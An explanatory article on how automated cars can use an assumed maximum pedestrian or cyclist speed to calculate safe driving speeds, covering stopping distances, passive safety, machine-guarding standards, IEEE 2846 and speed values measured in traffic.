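# Using a Road User's Maximum Possible Speed to Decide How Far an Automated Car Must Slow Down

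## The person at the kerb and the two ways to plan for them

The software that drives an automated car on city streets has to set a speed while it is uncertain what people on foot will do next. One way to do this is worst-case planning. Engineers assume a maximum speed at which a person could move, called the speed bound, and the software drives so that the car can avoid hitting the person even if they head for its path at that speed. The idea is older than automated cars and came to them from factory safety by way of mobile robots.

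A car is travelling at 50 km/h down an ordinary street, and fifteen metres ahead a person stands at the kerb, facing the road. They may be waiting for the car to pass, waiting for a lift, or reading a phone and about to step out. The car's cameras and laser scanners can measure the person's position and their speed, which is currently zero. No sensor can measure whether the person intends to cross, and the person may well not have decided.

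### Guessing and bounding

Software can try to guess what the person at the kerb will do. In *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*, Koschi, Pek and colleagues sorted existing prediction methods by their output. Some predict a single behaviour, such as whether the person will cross or which path they will most likely take. Others assign probabilities to several behaviours, for instance by considering where the person might be heading. A bounded prediction instead marks out a region of the street that contains every position the person could reach, given stated limits on how people move. This region is called a reachable set.

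A person standing at the kerb is usually most likely to stay there, so a planner that relies on the most likely outcome keeps the car at 50 km/h. Its prediction will be right nearly every time, but it leaves no safety margin for the times when the person steps into the road.

A probabilistic prediction includes the chance that a person will step out, but some people still will. Suppose a predictor correctly gives each person at the kerb a one in a thousand chance of stepping out. A car that passes 500 such people a day will meet one who steps out about every other day. Whether the car has slowed down for that person depends on a threshold that the engineers chose beforehand, the probability below which the car does not slow down. In *Provably Safe Motion of Mobile Robots in Human Environments*, Liu, Roehm and colleagues object to probabilistic planners because such planners accept a small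 chance of collision, which the researchers consider unacceptable for heavy robots such as those that move goods around a plant. Their objection is a judgement about how much risk is tolerable, not about the mathematics, and human drivers also accept some chance of a collision whenever they pass a bus stop.

A bounded prediction supports a stronger but conditional claim. The moving car will not hit the person if they stay under the speed bound, the sensors have located them correctly, and the brakes perform as well as the plan requires. Engineers need a defensible maximum speed to make this claim, but they don't need to know what the person was thinking or how often people like them step out. The maximum is also much easier to check against recordings than a model of human intention.

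The drawback of worst-case planning is that it treats everyone at the kerb as an equal risk, whether they are a commuter waiting for a bus or a child with a ball. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) makes the common criticism that worst-case methods guarantee safety by covering all possible manoeuvres, but that this also tends to make them too conservative, which hurts the car's performance or leaves the planner with too few workable plans.

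A planner can use both methods. *SanDRA* (2025), a planning system built around a large language model, uses the most likely trajectories of other vehicles to account for interaction with traffic and to discard options that would break traffic rules. For safety, it uses bounded sets to mark the places its own car must not enter.

### How far a car travels before it stops

A car takes time to respond when a person moves, because the sensors have to register the movement, the software has to interpret it and trigger the brakes, and the brakes have to build up force. Response time is the total delay from the person's first movement to the moment the brakes take effect. The car continues at its original speed v during this delay, so it travels v·t metres in a response time of t seconds.

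Braking comes after that. At a steady deceleration a, the car needs v/a seconds to come to rest. Its average speed over that stretch is half of v, so it covers another v²/2a metres. Together:

stopping distance = v·t + v²/2a

If a car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, it needs 19 m and a little over 2.2 seconds to stop from 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). It travels 6.9 m before the brakes take effect and 12.1 m while braking.

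The person at the kerb is 15 m away. If they step out now and are in the car's path when it gets there, a car travelling at 50 km/h hits them at about 29 km/h. From 40 km/h it would stop after 13.3 m, just short of them, and from 30 km/h after 8.5 m. Small differences in speed matter this much because braking distance grows with the square of speed. On a wet road with half the grip, the braking distance doubles, and the total stopping distance from 50 km/h rises to 31 m. A planner that assumes dry-road braking on a wet day can't guarantee that the car will stop in time, however carefully the pedestrian's speed bound was chosen.

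### Passive safety

Nobody can promise that an automated car will never be in a collision, and Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2011) explain why in *Relaxing the Inevitable Collision State Concept to Address Provably Safe Mobile Robot*. After one second, an unpredictable person could be anywhere inside a disc centred on where they stand now, with a radius equal to their top speed multiplied by one second. After two seconds the disc is twice as wide. If the car plans far enough ahead, the disc covers the whole street, so no route stays clear of it for ever.

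They settle for a weaker guarantee, on the principle that it is better to guarantee something than nothing. Under this guarantee, called passive safety, the robot will be at rest if a collision happens. Maček, Vasquez and colleagues had set out the definition in 2009, in *Towards Safe Vehicle Navigation in Dynamic Urban Scenarios*, while developing navigation software for the SmartTer, a passenger car that researchers had equipped to drive itself. A state is passively safe if the car has at least one way to brake from it to a stop without a collision. The planner therefore has to look ahead only for as long as braking takes, which is about 2.2 seconds in the example above. A disc that has grown for that long still leaves some of the street free.

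Under this definition, a stationary car keeps its guarantee even if a person runs into its side, possibly painfully. In the formal version by Bouraine and colleagues, a robot at rest counts as safe even while something is touching it. Passive safety also does not grade collisions by severity. A bump at 2 km/h breaks the guarantee just as an impact at 50 km/h does, although only the faster one is likely to kill someone.

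Passive safety also allows a car to stop in a dangerous place. Maček and colleagues point out that it relies mostly on others to avoid a collision, and they give the example of a vehicle that drives onto a railway track. The manoeuvre is passively safe because the vehicle would have time to stop before the train hit it, but the train may be unable to avoid the collision. Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer wrote in *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles* (2013) that the notion still allows a robot to "go kamikaze and stop in unsafe places". On a city street, the equivalent might be a car that stops across a cycle lane just ahead of a fast cyclist.

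Both groups also use a stricter condition, passive friendly safety, which requires the vehicle to also leave the other party enough room to stop. The planner calculates this stopping distance from the other party's speed, braking ability and reaction time, so it has to assume more about them than a top speed. The extra room is small for pedestrians, who can usually stop within a step or two, but it matters more for cyclists and motorcyclists.

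One advantage of passive safety, as Bouraine and colleagues note, is that there would be no collisions if everything that moves obeyed it. Pedestrians are not bound by it, so the car has to take responsibility for avoiding collisions while it is moving.

### From stamping presses to streets

Factory engineers faced this problem first, when they had to protect workers' hands from machines. A stamping press can take off fingers. A light curtain, a row of beams in front of the press, can trigger a stop when a hand breaks it, but the hand keeps moving while the press stops, so the curtain has to stand some distance away. OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool*, a guide from the US workplace safety regulator, gives a way to calculate this distance for mechanical power presses without predicting whether the worker will reach in. The distance is an assumed hand speed of 63 inches per second (1.6 m/s) multiplied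 by the total time the system needs to detect the hand and stop the press, plus an allowance for how far a hand can get through the curtain before the beams detect it.

*Evaluating the OSHA hand speed constant for stamping press applications* (Garnett, Davis and colleagues, 2018) traces that 1.6 m/s to a 1935 study in which a researcher named Löbl measured five men, whose hands all started from one fixed position. Garnett's team tested 60 students on presses' two-button controls, where the hand travels from a button to the danger point. From the lower buttons, the 95th-percentile speed was 1.51 m/s, within the official constant. From the upper buttons it was 2.825 m/s, and the constant would have protected fewer than one in ten of those tested. If a press needs 0.3 seconds to stop, the constant calls for a separation of 48 cm, but a hand at 2.825 m/s covers 85 cm in that time. The formula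 was sound, but the speed put into it was too low for the upper buttons, and a planner for cars can fail in the same way.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of the international standard ISO 13855, applies the same reasoning to whole bodies as well as hands. It requires enough distance between a safeguard and the hazard that a person who trips the safeguard cannot reach the hazard before it has ceased. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, calculates this minimum distance as the approach speed multiplied by the overall time to reach a safe state, plus allowances for reach and for effects such as measurement error. For a person on foot, the approach speed is a walking speed. The standard does not account for running, jumping or falling, and it covers only people aged 14 and over. These limits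 are sensible on a factory floor, but they exclude a ten-year-old at the kerb who runs after a ball, because of both the child's age and the running.

The 2024 edition also added a calculation for mobile machines when the direction of the person's approach is unknown. According to Pilz, the formula still includes the distance the person could walk and adds the distance the machine travels. If the machine holds its speed until the brakes take effect, the distance it travels is the stopping distance from the car example.

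Designers of mobile robots had been using much the same model for years. Liu and colleagues describe two crude assumptions about people in the industrial standards. The standard for driverless trucks assumes that people will always stop. ISO 13855 and the standard for personal care robots assume that people always move at full speed, which is the assumption engineers usually apply. Research on motion planning expressed this second assumption geometrically. In 2008 van den Berg and Overmars treated each moving obstacle as a disc that grows at the obstacle's maximum speed. They showed how to compute the quickest path that avoids all the discs, which takes milliseconds even when there are many. Bouraine and colleagues also used growing discs, and added the requirement that the robot can always brake to a stop in time.

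The 2013 paper by Mitsch and colleagues supplied machine-checked proofs. Obstacles in their model may move however they like, provided they move continuously and stay below a known maximum speed. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, extended the work and explained where each term of the safe distance comes from. For a robot that does not accelerate, and with V for the obstacle's maximum speed, the condition simplifies to:

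distance > (v·t + v²/2a) + V·(t + v/a)

The first bracket is the robot's stopping distance. The second is its stopping time, so the last term is how far the obstacle could come towards the robot before the robot stops. Apart from the allowances, this is the ISO sum for a moving machine. The proof shows that no collision can happen while the robot moves, as long as the real robot and obstacles fit the model, which a theorem prover cannot check.

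The simulated robot that Liu and colleagues used had a top speed of 1.5 m/s, an acceleration limit of 1.5 m/s² and a control delay of 0.1 seconds. If it brakes at that limit from top speed, it stops in 1.1 seconds, after 0.9 m. The car at 50 km/h covers about twenty times that distance but takes only twice as long to stop, so the person's disc is only about twice as wide for the car as for the robot. However, the car has far less freedom to go round the disc, because it has to keep to its lane and people on the pavement are within a metre or two of that lane along most of its route.

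Koschi and colleagues say they were the first to build a bounded prediction specifically for pedestrians near roads. One of their test cases, published in 2018, resembles the scene at the kerb. A car approaches an intersection at 13.8 m/s, just under 50 km/h, while a pedestrian walks towards the crossing at 1.35 m/s against a red light, too close to the road to stop before entering it. The planner avoids a collision by swerving into the lane to the left. Half a second later the pedestrian is on the crossing, and at 13.8 m/s the car can still avoid them only by swerving, which won't work if another vehicle is in that lane. At 12.5 m/s, less than 5 km/h slower, the car can brake in time.

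## From a speed bound to a safe driving speed

A car's stopping distance determines whether it can stop before it draws level with the person at the kerb, but not whether that person could be in the road by then. Someone right beside the car's path can step in front of it almost at once, while someone three metres away has to cover that distance first. An upper bound on the person's speed gives the minimum time this takes.

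### The arrival-time rule

The lateral gap, d, is the sideways distance between the person and the strip of road that the car will sweep, wing mirrors included. Dividing it by the speed bound V gives the arrival time T, the shortest time in which the person could reach the car's path:

T = d / V

If the car can always be at rest within T seconds, a person who stays under the bound cannot touch it while it is moving. The car needs t seconds to respond and v/a seconds to brake, so t + v/a must not exceed T. Rearranging that gives a limit on the car's speed:

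v ≤ a(T − t)

This rule does not depend on the distance to the person along the road. A car that follows it will have stopped before the person can get into its path, whether they were five metres ahead or fifty. The car may stop with its bonnet already past the person, who may then walk into its side. Passive safety allows this collision.

The robot proofs by Mitsch and colleagues include a slightly different form of this rule. Their basic test, which uses the straight-line distance to the obstacle, can be needlessly strict, for instance when the robot is driving in a small circle. They therefore added a second test, which requires the obstacle's distance from the robot's intended curve to exceed V(t + v/a). This is the arrival-time rule before rearrangement. They proved that a robot is passively safe if it passes either test.

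Bryant Walker Smith (2015), in *Regulation and the Risk of Inaction*, applied the same reasoning to an ordinary residential street. A parking lane leaves 3 m between the car and the kerb, nothing blocks the driver's view, and a pedestrian steps out at a walking speed of 1.4 m/s. The pedestrian reaches the car's path in 3/1.4, or 2.14, seconds. Smith's average driver takes 1 second to react and then brakes at half the acceleration of gravity (0.5 g, or 4.9 m/s²). With the remaining 1.14 seconds for braking, the driver can stop in time from 5.6 m/s, or 20 km/h. Smith's hypothetical automated car reacts in half a second and brakes at 0.7 g (6.86 m/s²), so it can stop in time from 11.3 m/s, about 40 km/h.

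The quicker response and the stronger braking contribute about equally. Either one alone would raise the driver's safe speed from 20 km/h to 28 or 29 km/h. Smith concluded that if automated cars travel slowly on a street, perhaps human drivers should go even slower.

The footnotes in *Autonomes Fahren*, the volume that contains the chapter, misprint the formula, dividing the pedestrian's speed by the distance instead of the distance by the speed. Taken literally, the formula gives the human driver a maximum speed of −2.6 m/s. The printed results are correct and match the formula with the ratio corrected.

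Smith's braking figure for the human driver is also somewhat optimistic. Greibe (2007), in *Braking distance, friction and behaviour*, a study for the Danish Road Directorate, reports that American road designers use 3.4 m/s², a deceleration that about 90% of motorists exceed. At that deceleration, Smith's driver would have to keep to 14 km/h.

### How much the bound matters

Smith's 1.4 m/s is a walking speed, but people sometimes run into the road. The table uses his 3 m gap with four higher speed bounds, from 2.0 m/s (a brisk walk) to 12.4 m/s (about the top speed of the fastest sprinters). The automated car again responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6.86 m/s², and the human driver responds in 1 second and brakes at 4.9 m/s².

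| Speed bound | Arrival time | Safe speed, automated car | Safe speed, human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m/s | 2.14 s | 41 km/h | 20 km/h |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.50 s | 25 km/h | 9 km/h |
| 2.78 m/s | 1.08 s | 14 km/h | 1 km/h |
| 4.6 m/s | 0.65 s | 4 km/h | none |
| 12.4 m/s | 0.24 s | none | none |

"None" means that the person could reach the car's path before the brakes take effect. For the automated car, this happens at any bound above 6 m/s, because a person moving at 6 m/s covers the 3 m to the path in half a second, which is the car's response time. Even a crawling car then has no guarantee under this rule, and better brakes would not help.

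As the bound on the road user's speed rises, the safe driving speed falls fastest just above walking pace. Raising the bound from 1.4 to 1.5 m/s lowers the safe speed by 3.5 km/h, whereas raising it from 2.0 to 2.1 m/s lowers the safe speed by 1.8 km/h. A difference of a few tenths of a metre per second in the assumed walking speed can therefore determine whether the car can drive at a normal residential speed.

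Steering away from the kerb also helps. At a bound of 2.0 m/s, each extra metre of lateral gap raises the safe speed by 12 km/h, so moving over by half a metre allows 31 km/h instead of 25. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work that found lateral distance to be the most important thing a path planner can adjust under such uncertainty. In a scenario from *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020), a pedestrian has halted at the centre line to let an automated car pass. The car moves as far from the pedestrian as its lane allows and passes slowly.

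Many streets have no empty parking lane to provide the 3 m. If the person stands 1 m from the automated car's path, the car's safe speed is 5 km/h with a bound of 1.4 m/s and zero with a bound of 2.0 m/s.

### Stopping short, or getting past first

The arrival-time rule is stricter than it needs to be, because it treats someone far down the road like someone beside the bumper. A planner can do better if it also uses x, the distance from the car's front bumper to the person's line, meaning an imaginary line straight across the road from where the person stands. With L for the length of the car, the car is safe if it meets any one of these conditions:

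- It can stop short of the line: v·t + v²/2a ≤ x.
- It can be at rest by the arrival time: v ≤ a(T − t).
- It can clear the line, rear bumper included, before the arrival time: (x + L)/v ≤ T.

Automated driving software already uses the first condition in various forms. A safety guard described in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) converts the measured distance to a hazard into the highest speed from which the car can stop, and brakes if the car is going faster. The formula has no term for response time and relies on a buffer subtracted from the measured distance, so the buffer has to be generous. With 15 m available and braking at 6.86 m/s², the formula without a buffer allows 52 km/h, but a car that takes half a second to respond can stop in that distance only from 41 km/h or less.

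*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (2025) builds test cases for junctions in which the car under test has two options. It may stop before the area where the two routes cross, or it may go through if another vehicle arriving at its maximum speed could not get there first. Going through also requires enough free road on the far side to brake behind a stationary vehicle. Similarly, a car cannot count on clearing the path of a person at the kerb if a queue of traffic has formed just beyond it.

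Suppose a car 5 m long is travelling at 50 km/h, with a lateral gap of 3 m and a bound of 2.0 m/s on the person's speed. The car needs 2.5 seconds to stop, but the arrival time is only 1.5 seconds, so it fails the arrival-time rule. It can stop short of the person's line if the line is at least 21.0 m ahead. It can clear the line if the line is no more than 15.8 m ahead, because the car covers 20.8 m in 1.5 seconds and its full 5 m length must get past. If the line is between about 16 m and 21 m ahead, neither is guaranteed.

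Suppose the person sets off when the car is 18 m away. If the car brakes, its front bumper reaches the line after 1.6 seconds, just after the person does, and the car is still travelling at 23 km/h. If the car continues at 50 km/h, its front has passed the line when the person arrives but its rear has not, so the person walks into its side. To prevent this, the planner has to slow the car down before it gets within 21 m.

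Braking is also the wrong response once the car is close enough to clear the line before the person arrives. At 14 m, a car that holds its speed is past the line after 1.4 seconds. If the car brakes instead, it is still across the line and moving at 25 km/h when the person arrives. An emergency brake that fires whenever someone steps off the kerb would undo a guarantee that depended on the car not stopping.

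The same problem occurs at yellow lights. Chang, Franz and Lu (2012), in *Design and Evaluation of a Dynamic Dilemma Zone System*, trace it to a 1960 model of a "dilemma zone", the stretch of road in which a driver can neither stop comfortably at the line nor get through the junction safely on yellow. The duration of the yellow light corresponds to the arrival time. Engineers can change signal timing, and the system that Chang and colleagues tested extended the green or held every direction at red when its sensors detected a vehicle at risk. A car at the kerb can't change a pedestrian's timing, so it can only adjust its own speed and position.

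At a bound of 1.4 m/s the zone disappears. The arrival time rises to 2.14 seconds, so the car can clear any line up to 24.8 m ahead and stop short of any line beyond 21.0 m. Between those distances it can do either, which *Roundabout Dilemma Zone Data Mining and Forecasting with Trajectory Prediction* (2024) calls an option zone. Under this bound the automated car can hold 50 km/h past the person, even though the arrival-time rule alone would limit it to about 40 km/h. Smith's human driver does not get a comparable benefit, because the slower reaction and weaker braking mean that at every speed above 20 km/h there are distances at which the driver can neither stop nor clear the line.

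All these distances assume that the person walks straight across, but a speed bound alone allows any direction. A person heading diagonally towards the oncoming car at 2.0 m/s could meet it about 4 m before the line, so covering that case moves the far edge of the zone from 21 m to 25 m and the near edge by only about 20 cm. At 1.4 m/s there is still no zone, although the overlap shrinks to less than 2 m. The arrival-time rule does not change, because walking straight across is the quickest way into the car's path.

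A busy pavement can also require conflicting responses. At the 2.0 m/s bound, a car doing 50 km/h can avoid hitting a person 15 m ahead by keeping going and a person 25 m ahead by braking, but it cannot do both if they step out at once. The arrival-time rule avoids this conflict because the car responds to everyone by braking, so it only has to obey the lowest limit that applies to any of them.

### While the person stands still

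Worst-case planning ignores how long the person has been standing at the kerb, although a human driver would probably be somewhat reassured if they had stood there for a minute. The person could start to move at any moment, and the arrival time is measured from that moment, so the planner uses the same 1.5 seconds every time it repeats its check.

In their simpler models, Mitsch and colleagues let an obstacle change its motion only when the robot also made a decision. They then let obstacles change speed and direction at any time, and any number of times, between the robot's decisions, and the guarantee still held. The calculation works even if the person gives no warning. The plain rule even assumes that they reach full speed instantly, although a planner can allow for the time a standing person needs to accelerate.

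The limit on the car's speed ends once the car is close enough to clear the person's line before the person could reach it. With the 2.0 m/s bound, a car approaching at 50 km/h has to slow to 25 km/h by the time it is 6.9 m from the line, because from there on it could not stop before the line at any higher speed. At 5.3 m it can clear the line before the person could arrive, even at 25 km/h, and it may speed up again if the road beyond is free. The car therefore needs to travel at its lowest speed for less than two metres. Slowing to that speed takes much more distance. At 3.4 m/s², which Greibe describes as comfortable for most motorists, the car has to start braking about 28 m from the line.

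Some planners instead lift the limit by assigning responsibility. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) describes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules from the company Mobileye. Under these rules, a pedestrian standing on a residential road might similarly set off in a straight line in any direction. But if the pedestrian is on the pavement at a zebra crossing with a red light, the car has priority and may assume that they will stay put. It can then drive at normal speed, and if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop, the car is not responsible. The red light doesn't change how soon the pedestrian could reach the car's path, so this exception rests on a decision about responsibility and doesn't physically guarantee that the car will avoid a collision.

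### Weaker brakes, measurement errors and contact with the side

The safe speed is proportional to the braking the car can achieve, so losing a quarter of its grip lowers its safe speed by a quarter. Whether 0.7 g is a cautious assumption depends on the measurements used. *VLM-VPI* (2026), a system for handling encounters with pedestrians, treats it as close to the limit on a good dry road. *Vehicle Deceleration Levels during Wet-to-Dry Transitions on an Asphalt Surface* (Ahrens, Arnold and colleagues, 2026) reports higher averages for two modern cars with anti-lock brakes: 0.90 g and 0.96 g when dry, and 0.79 g and 0.82 g when wet.

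However, averages from one stretch of asphalt are a poor basis for a guarantee. Müller and Müller, in *Comparison of standardised roughness measurement methods and friction potential tests*, used 2,080 full-braking measurements from a route on ordinary roads in and around Berlin. Available friction on dry asphalt ranged from 0.66 to 1.05, roughly equal to the achievable braking in g, so the worst dry spots fall short of 0.7 g. The range extends down to 0.5 when moist and wet roads are included.

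At 0.5 g, the automated car's safe speed for a 2.0 m/s bound and a 3 m gap falls from 25 to 18 km/h. Its stopping distance from 50 km/h grows to 26.6 m, so the zone where it can neither stop nor clear in time now runs from 16 m to 26.6 m. The zone also returns at the 1.4 m/s bound, where it runs from 24.8 m to 26.6 m. Graubohm and colleagues note that braking in winter can fall below 1 m/s², which would reduce the safe speed at the 2.0 m/s bound to less than 4 km/h.

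The car therefore has to detect the condition of the road surface. *Decelerations for Vehicles with Anti-Lock Brake Systems (ABS) during Wet-to-Dry Transitions* (Miller, King and Siegmund, 2025) found that braking returned to dry levels only once less than a quarter of the surface was wet, so a planner should treat a half-dry street as wet. In 216 tests with a sport-utility vehicle, *The Effect of Tire Tread Depth on Antilock-Brake System (ABS) Decelerations* (Miller, King and Siegmund, 2026) found that tyre wear weakened wet braking only when the tread was down to 0.8 mm.

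Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, add slopes, bends, overheated brakes and puddles to the factors that reduce braking. They point out that braking depends on the grip under each tyre during the stop, which can be quite different from the road's average. Assuming a single worst case for all conditions would make cars drive very slowly even on a dry summer day, so they propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow sets, each with its own limits and its own proof. This shifts the uncertainty to whether the car has correctly recognised which set it is in.

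Errors in measured position reduce the lateral gap the planner can rely on. If the sensors could be wrong by 20 cm, the planner has to treat a 3 m gap as 2.8 m, which lowers the safe speed at the 2.0 m/s bound from 25 to 22 km/h. An extra tenth of a second of response time lowers it by the same amount. The gap should also be measured to the nearest part of the person or anything they are pushing, such as an outstretched arm or the front of a pushchair. Mitsch and colleagues proved versions of their distance test with margins for errors in the robot's position and speed, and for brakes that deliver only a fraction of the expected force.

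The safe speed must also allow for acceleration, because the arrival-time rule assumes that the car holds its speed until the brakes take effect. A car accelerating at 2 m/s² when the person sets off gains 3.6 km/h during a half-second response, so its speed at that moment must be lower by the same amount.

The unsafe zone changes most with how the planner treats contact with the side of the car. Graubohm and colleagues check only whether the person could get in front of the car before its front has passed, because no choice of speed can rule out contact with the side. The car at 50 km/h then only has to get its front across the line in time, and with a 2.0 m/s bound its unsafe zone shrinks from about 5 m to less than 20 cm. But a person who walks into the side of a car doing 50 km/h may be badly hurt, so a planner that aims for passive safety has to include the car's full length. For long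 vehicles, the length matters even when the person's speed bound is a walking pace of 1.4 m/s. At that bound, a 12 m bus with the same brakes would have an unsafe zone from 18 m to 21 m, where the car had none.

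## Choosing the maximum speed to assume

Published figures for how fast a person on foot might move range from 1.4 m/s to 12.4 m/s, partly because several describe ordinary walking and were never meant as maxima. Under the lowest figure, an automated car may pass someone three metres from its path at about 40 km/h, while under the highest it may not move at all.

### Where the published values come from

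Graubohm and colleagues collected several candidates for the maximum speed, including the speeds of pedestrians in official safety tests. Others come from *Literature Review on Kinematic Properties of Road Users* (2022), for which a working group at IEEE, an engineering association, reviewed 30 technical documents. IEEE (2022) listed the pedestrian speeds in a slide overview of the group's work.

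| Speed | In km/h | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m/s | 5.0 | Pedestrians in Euro NCAP and EU tests |
| 1.6 m/s | 5.8 | Walking speed in ISO 13855 |
| 1.8 m/s | 6.5 | Fastest walk in a laboratory study |
| 2.0 m/s | 7.2 | Higher value from ISO 13855, about where walking turns into running |
| 2.8 m/s | 10.0 | A young child running |
| 4.0 m/s | 14.4 | Fastest jog in a laboratory study |
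| 4.6 m/s | 16.6 | Fastest jaywalker in a study at an intersection |
| 12.4 m/s | 44.6 | Fastest running speed in the IEEE review |

Euro NCAP, the programme that gives new cars in Europe their safety ratings, uses 5 km/h for a child dummy that emerges from behind a large parked vehicle. EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, uses the same speed in its pedestrian tests. Graubohm and colleagues object that even young children can run twice as fast, so the results have little relevance to open streets. The choice is even odder because 5 km/h is an adult's walking pace, while the dummy represents a running child of six or seven. ISO (2018) specified the dummy that way but left its speed to whoever carries out the test.

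Testing a car with a pedestrian moving at 5 km/h is useful, but it is a problem if a rule treats that speed as the fastest the car must ever handle. In the *Letter on Using Realistic Pedestrian and Cyclist Velocities*, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) and groups representing cyclists and pedestrians object to maximum values of 5 km/h for pedestrians and 15 km/h for cyclists. They argue that both figures are averages, so the rule would leave out the faster half of the population, who are walking and riding at their normal pace.

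The ISO 13855 values are limited to factory floors, where the standard assumes that people are at least 14 and do not run. Laboratory walking speeds are also too low, because people cross real roads faster. In one of the studies that IEEE reviewed, jaywalkers averaged 1.8 m/s, which was the maximum walking speed in the laboratory. In another, people at a crosswalk averaged 1.93 m/s, so a bound set at the laboratory maximum would be below their average speed. Smith's 1.4 m/s is lower than every average in the list.

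ISO has started work on a standard that might eventually help, *Basic human locomotion speed for ergonomic design*. According to its abstract, designers need to know how slowly people cross a road when timing pedestrian signals, and how fast people approach a machine when placing safeguards. However, the first part of the standard covers normal, steady walking, so it won't give a maximum speed for a running child.

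Cyclists and e-scooter riders are generally faster than pedestrians. The cyclists' average of 15 km/h is 4.2 m/s, not far below the speed of the fastest jaywalker, and an e-scooter at Germany's legal limit of 20 km/h travels at 5.6 m/s. At that speed, a rider heading straight for the car's path covers three metres in just over half a second. But a rider travelling along the road has to turn first, so considering only top speed overstates the danger. A planner can estimate it more accurately by also assuming a limit on how quickly the rider can turn.

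### What IEEE 2846 requires

IEEE 2846-2022 (IEEE, 2022) lists the features of other road users' motion that developers must put limits on. The overview covers seven driving situations. The car may be following another road user, driving beside one, or driving between one ahead and one behind. It may meet someone crossing the road, or have to briefly enter the path of someone coming the other way. The last two situations are intersections with and without road users hidden from view.

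For each situation, the working group considered pedestrians, cyclists, other vulnerable road users and vehicles separately, and asked which features of their motion matter for safety. If the car is behind a pedestrian, it only needs a limit on how sharply the pedestrian can slow down. If it is beside one, the sample list contains sideways speed, sideways acceleration and response time. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the list contains forward speed, rate of turning and response time. Cyclists have the same entries as pedestrians in these lists, so the two can differ only in the values assigned to those entries.

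The person at the kerb fits two of these situations. They are beside the car until they step off, and then they are crossing the road. If the car switches to the crossing limits only after the first step, it may have no time to respond, so a worst-case planner has to apply those limits from the start.

The standard gives no values for its limits. A typical entry requires a speed to stay below "v max" but leaves v max blank. Two companies could therefore both follow the standard on the same street while one assumes a maximum of 1.8 m/s and the other 4.6 m/s. Jack Weast of Mobileye, who chaired the working group, said in IEEE SA's *Driving Responsible Advancement of Automated Vehicles* that the next step was to agree on specific values with regulators, and compared this to how they set speed limits. In January 2022 the group could point to only two regulatory precedents, both about how hard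 vehicles brake.

They would both have to argue that their value covers what is reasonably foreseeable, which the standard defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". A speed of 12.4 m/s is technically possible, but a developer could reasonably say that a world-class sprinter at the kerb is not a credible case. A jaywalker moving at 4.6 m/s is harder to dismiss because researchers have measured one. The definition sets no minimum rate, so even a speed that occurs in one crossing in ten million is measurable if somebody records for long enough.

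Weast defended the approach in Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*. He said that the group had to give up on perfect safety because it would limit automated cars to 5 mph (8 km/h) or less, or keep them off the road. Calculations support him, since the arrival-time rule allowed only 4 km/h with a bound of 4.6 m/s and a gap of three metres. This is a good argument against the highest bounds, but it doesn't help choose among the lower ones.

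Choosing a sound bound does not remove other sources of error. For example, a car that places a pedestrian half a metre too far away can stay within every limit and still hit them. According to the scope in IEEE's *WG*, the working group's web page, the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

IEEE (2025) has since added guidance on finding the missing values, in IEEE 3321-2024. According to the project description, IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior*, developers choose values to suit the context, including the type of situation, the road and the objects that matter for safety, and update them as the situation changes. For example, a developer might raise the assumed maximum speed of a pedestrian who starts running. Developers then check how the safety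 model behaves with the chosen values and compare the result with their performance targets.

That last check could be misused. If one of the targets is to keep up with traffic, a developer can lower the bound until the car drives fast enough. The bound would then reflect how fast the company wants its cars to go rather than how fast people move. A developer can guard against this by settling the evidence for the bound before looking at its effect on the car.

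The amendment IEEE 2846a-2025 does not specify the numbers either. It adds situations such as lane changes and merging lanes, more types of road user, and advice on building complicated situations out of simple ones, but it does not prescribe how the car should behave in any of them. As of IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026), the approved draft was on sale and the formal version was due that summer. Eight companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia, then had votes in the working group, and regulators occasionally attended as observers.

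### Taking the bound from recorded traffic

Engineers can also base the maximum speed on recordings of real traffic. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) does this to supply values that IEEE 2846 leaves unspecified. It uses drone recordings from the campus of RWTH Aachen University in Germany, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. The recordings cover almost three hours on weekdays and include 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. A script treated each car in turn as the automated one, searched for four situations adapted from the standard, and stored how the other road users moved. The highest value for each type of road user became the upper bound.

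The script found 1,464 cases in which a pedestrian crossed, or started to cross, in front of a car away from a crosswalk. The highest pedestrian speed was 8.24 m/s (30 km/h), and the highest acceleration was 6.45 m/s². In the 173 cases with cyclists, the highest speed was 13.13 m/s (47 km/h). There was no separate category for e-scooters.

These bounds are hard to use. At 8.24 m/s, a pedestrian covers three metres in 0.36 seconds, before the car's brakes take effect, so the arrival-time rule would keep the car at a standstill. The cyclist was moving at nearly the speed limit for cars. This may have been a very fast rider, a moped that the software had labelled as a bicycle, or a tracking error. Certad and colleagues don't explain the speed, but they should have, because the bound rests on this one rider.

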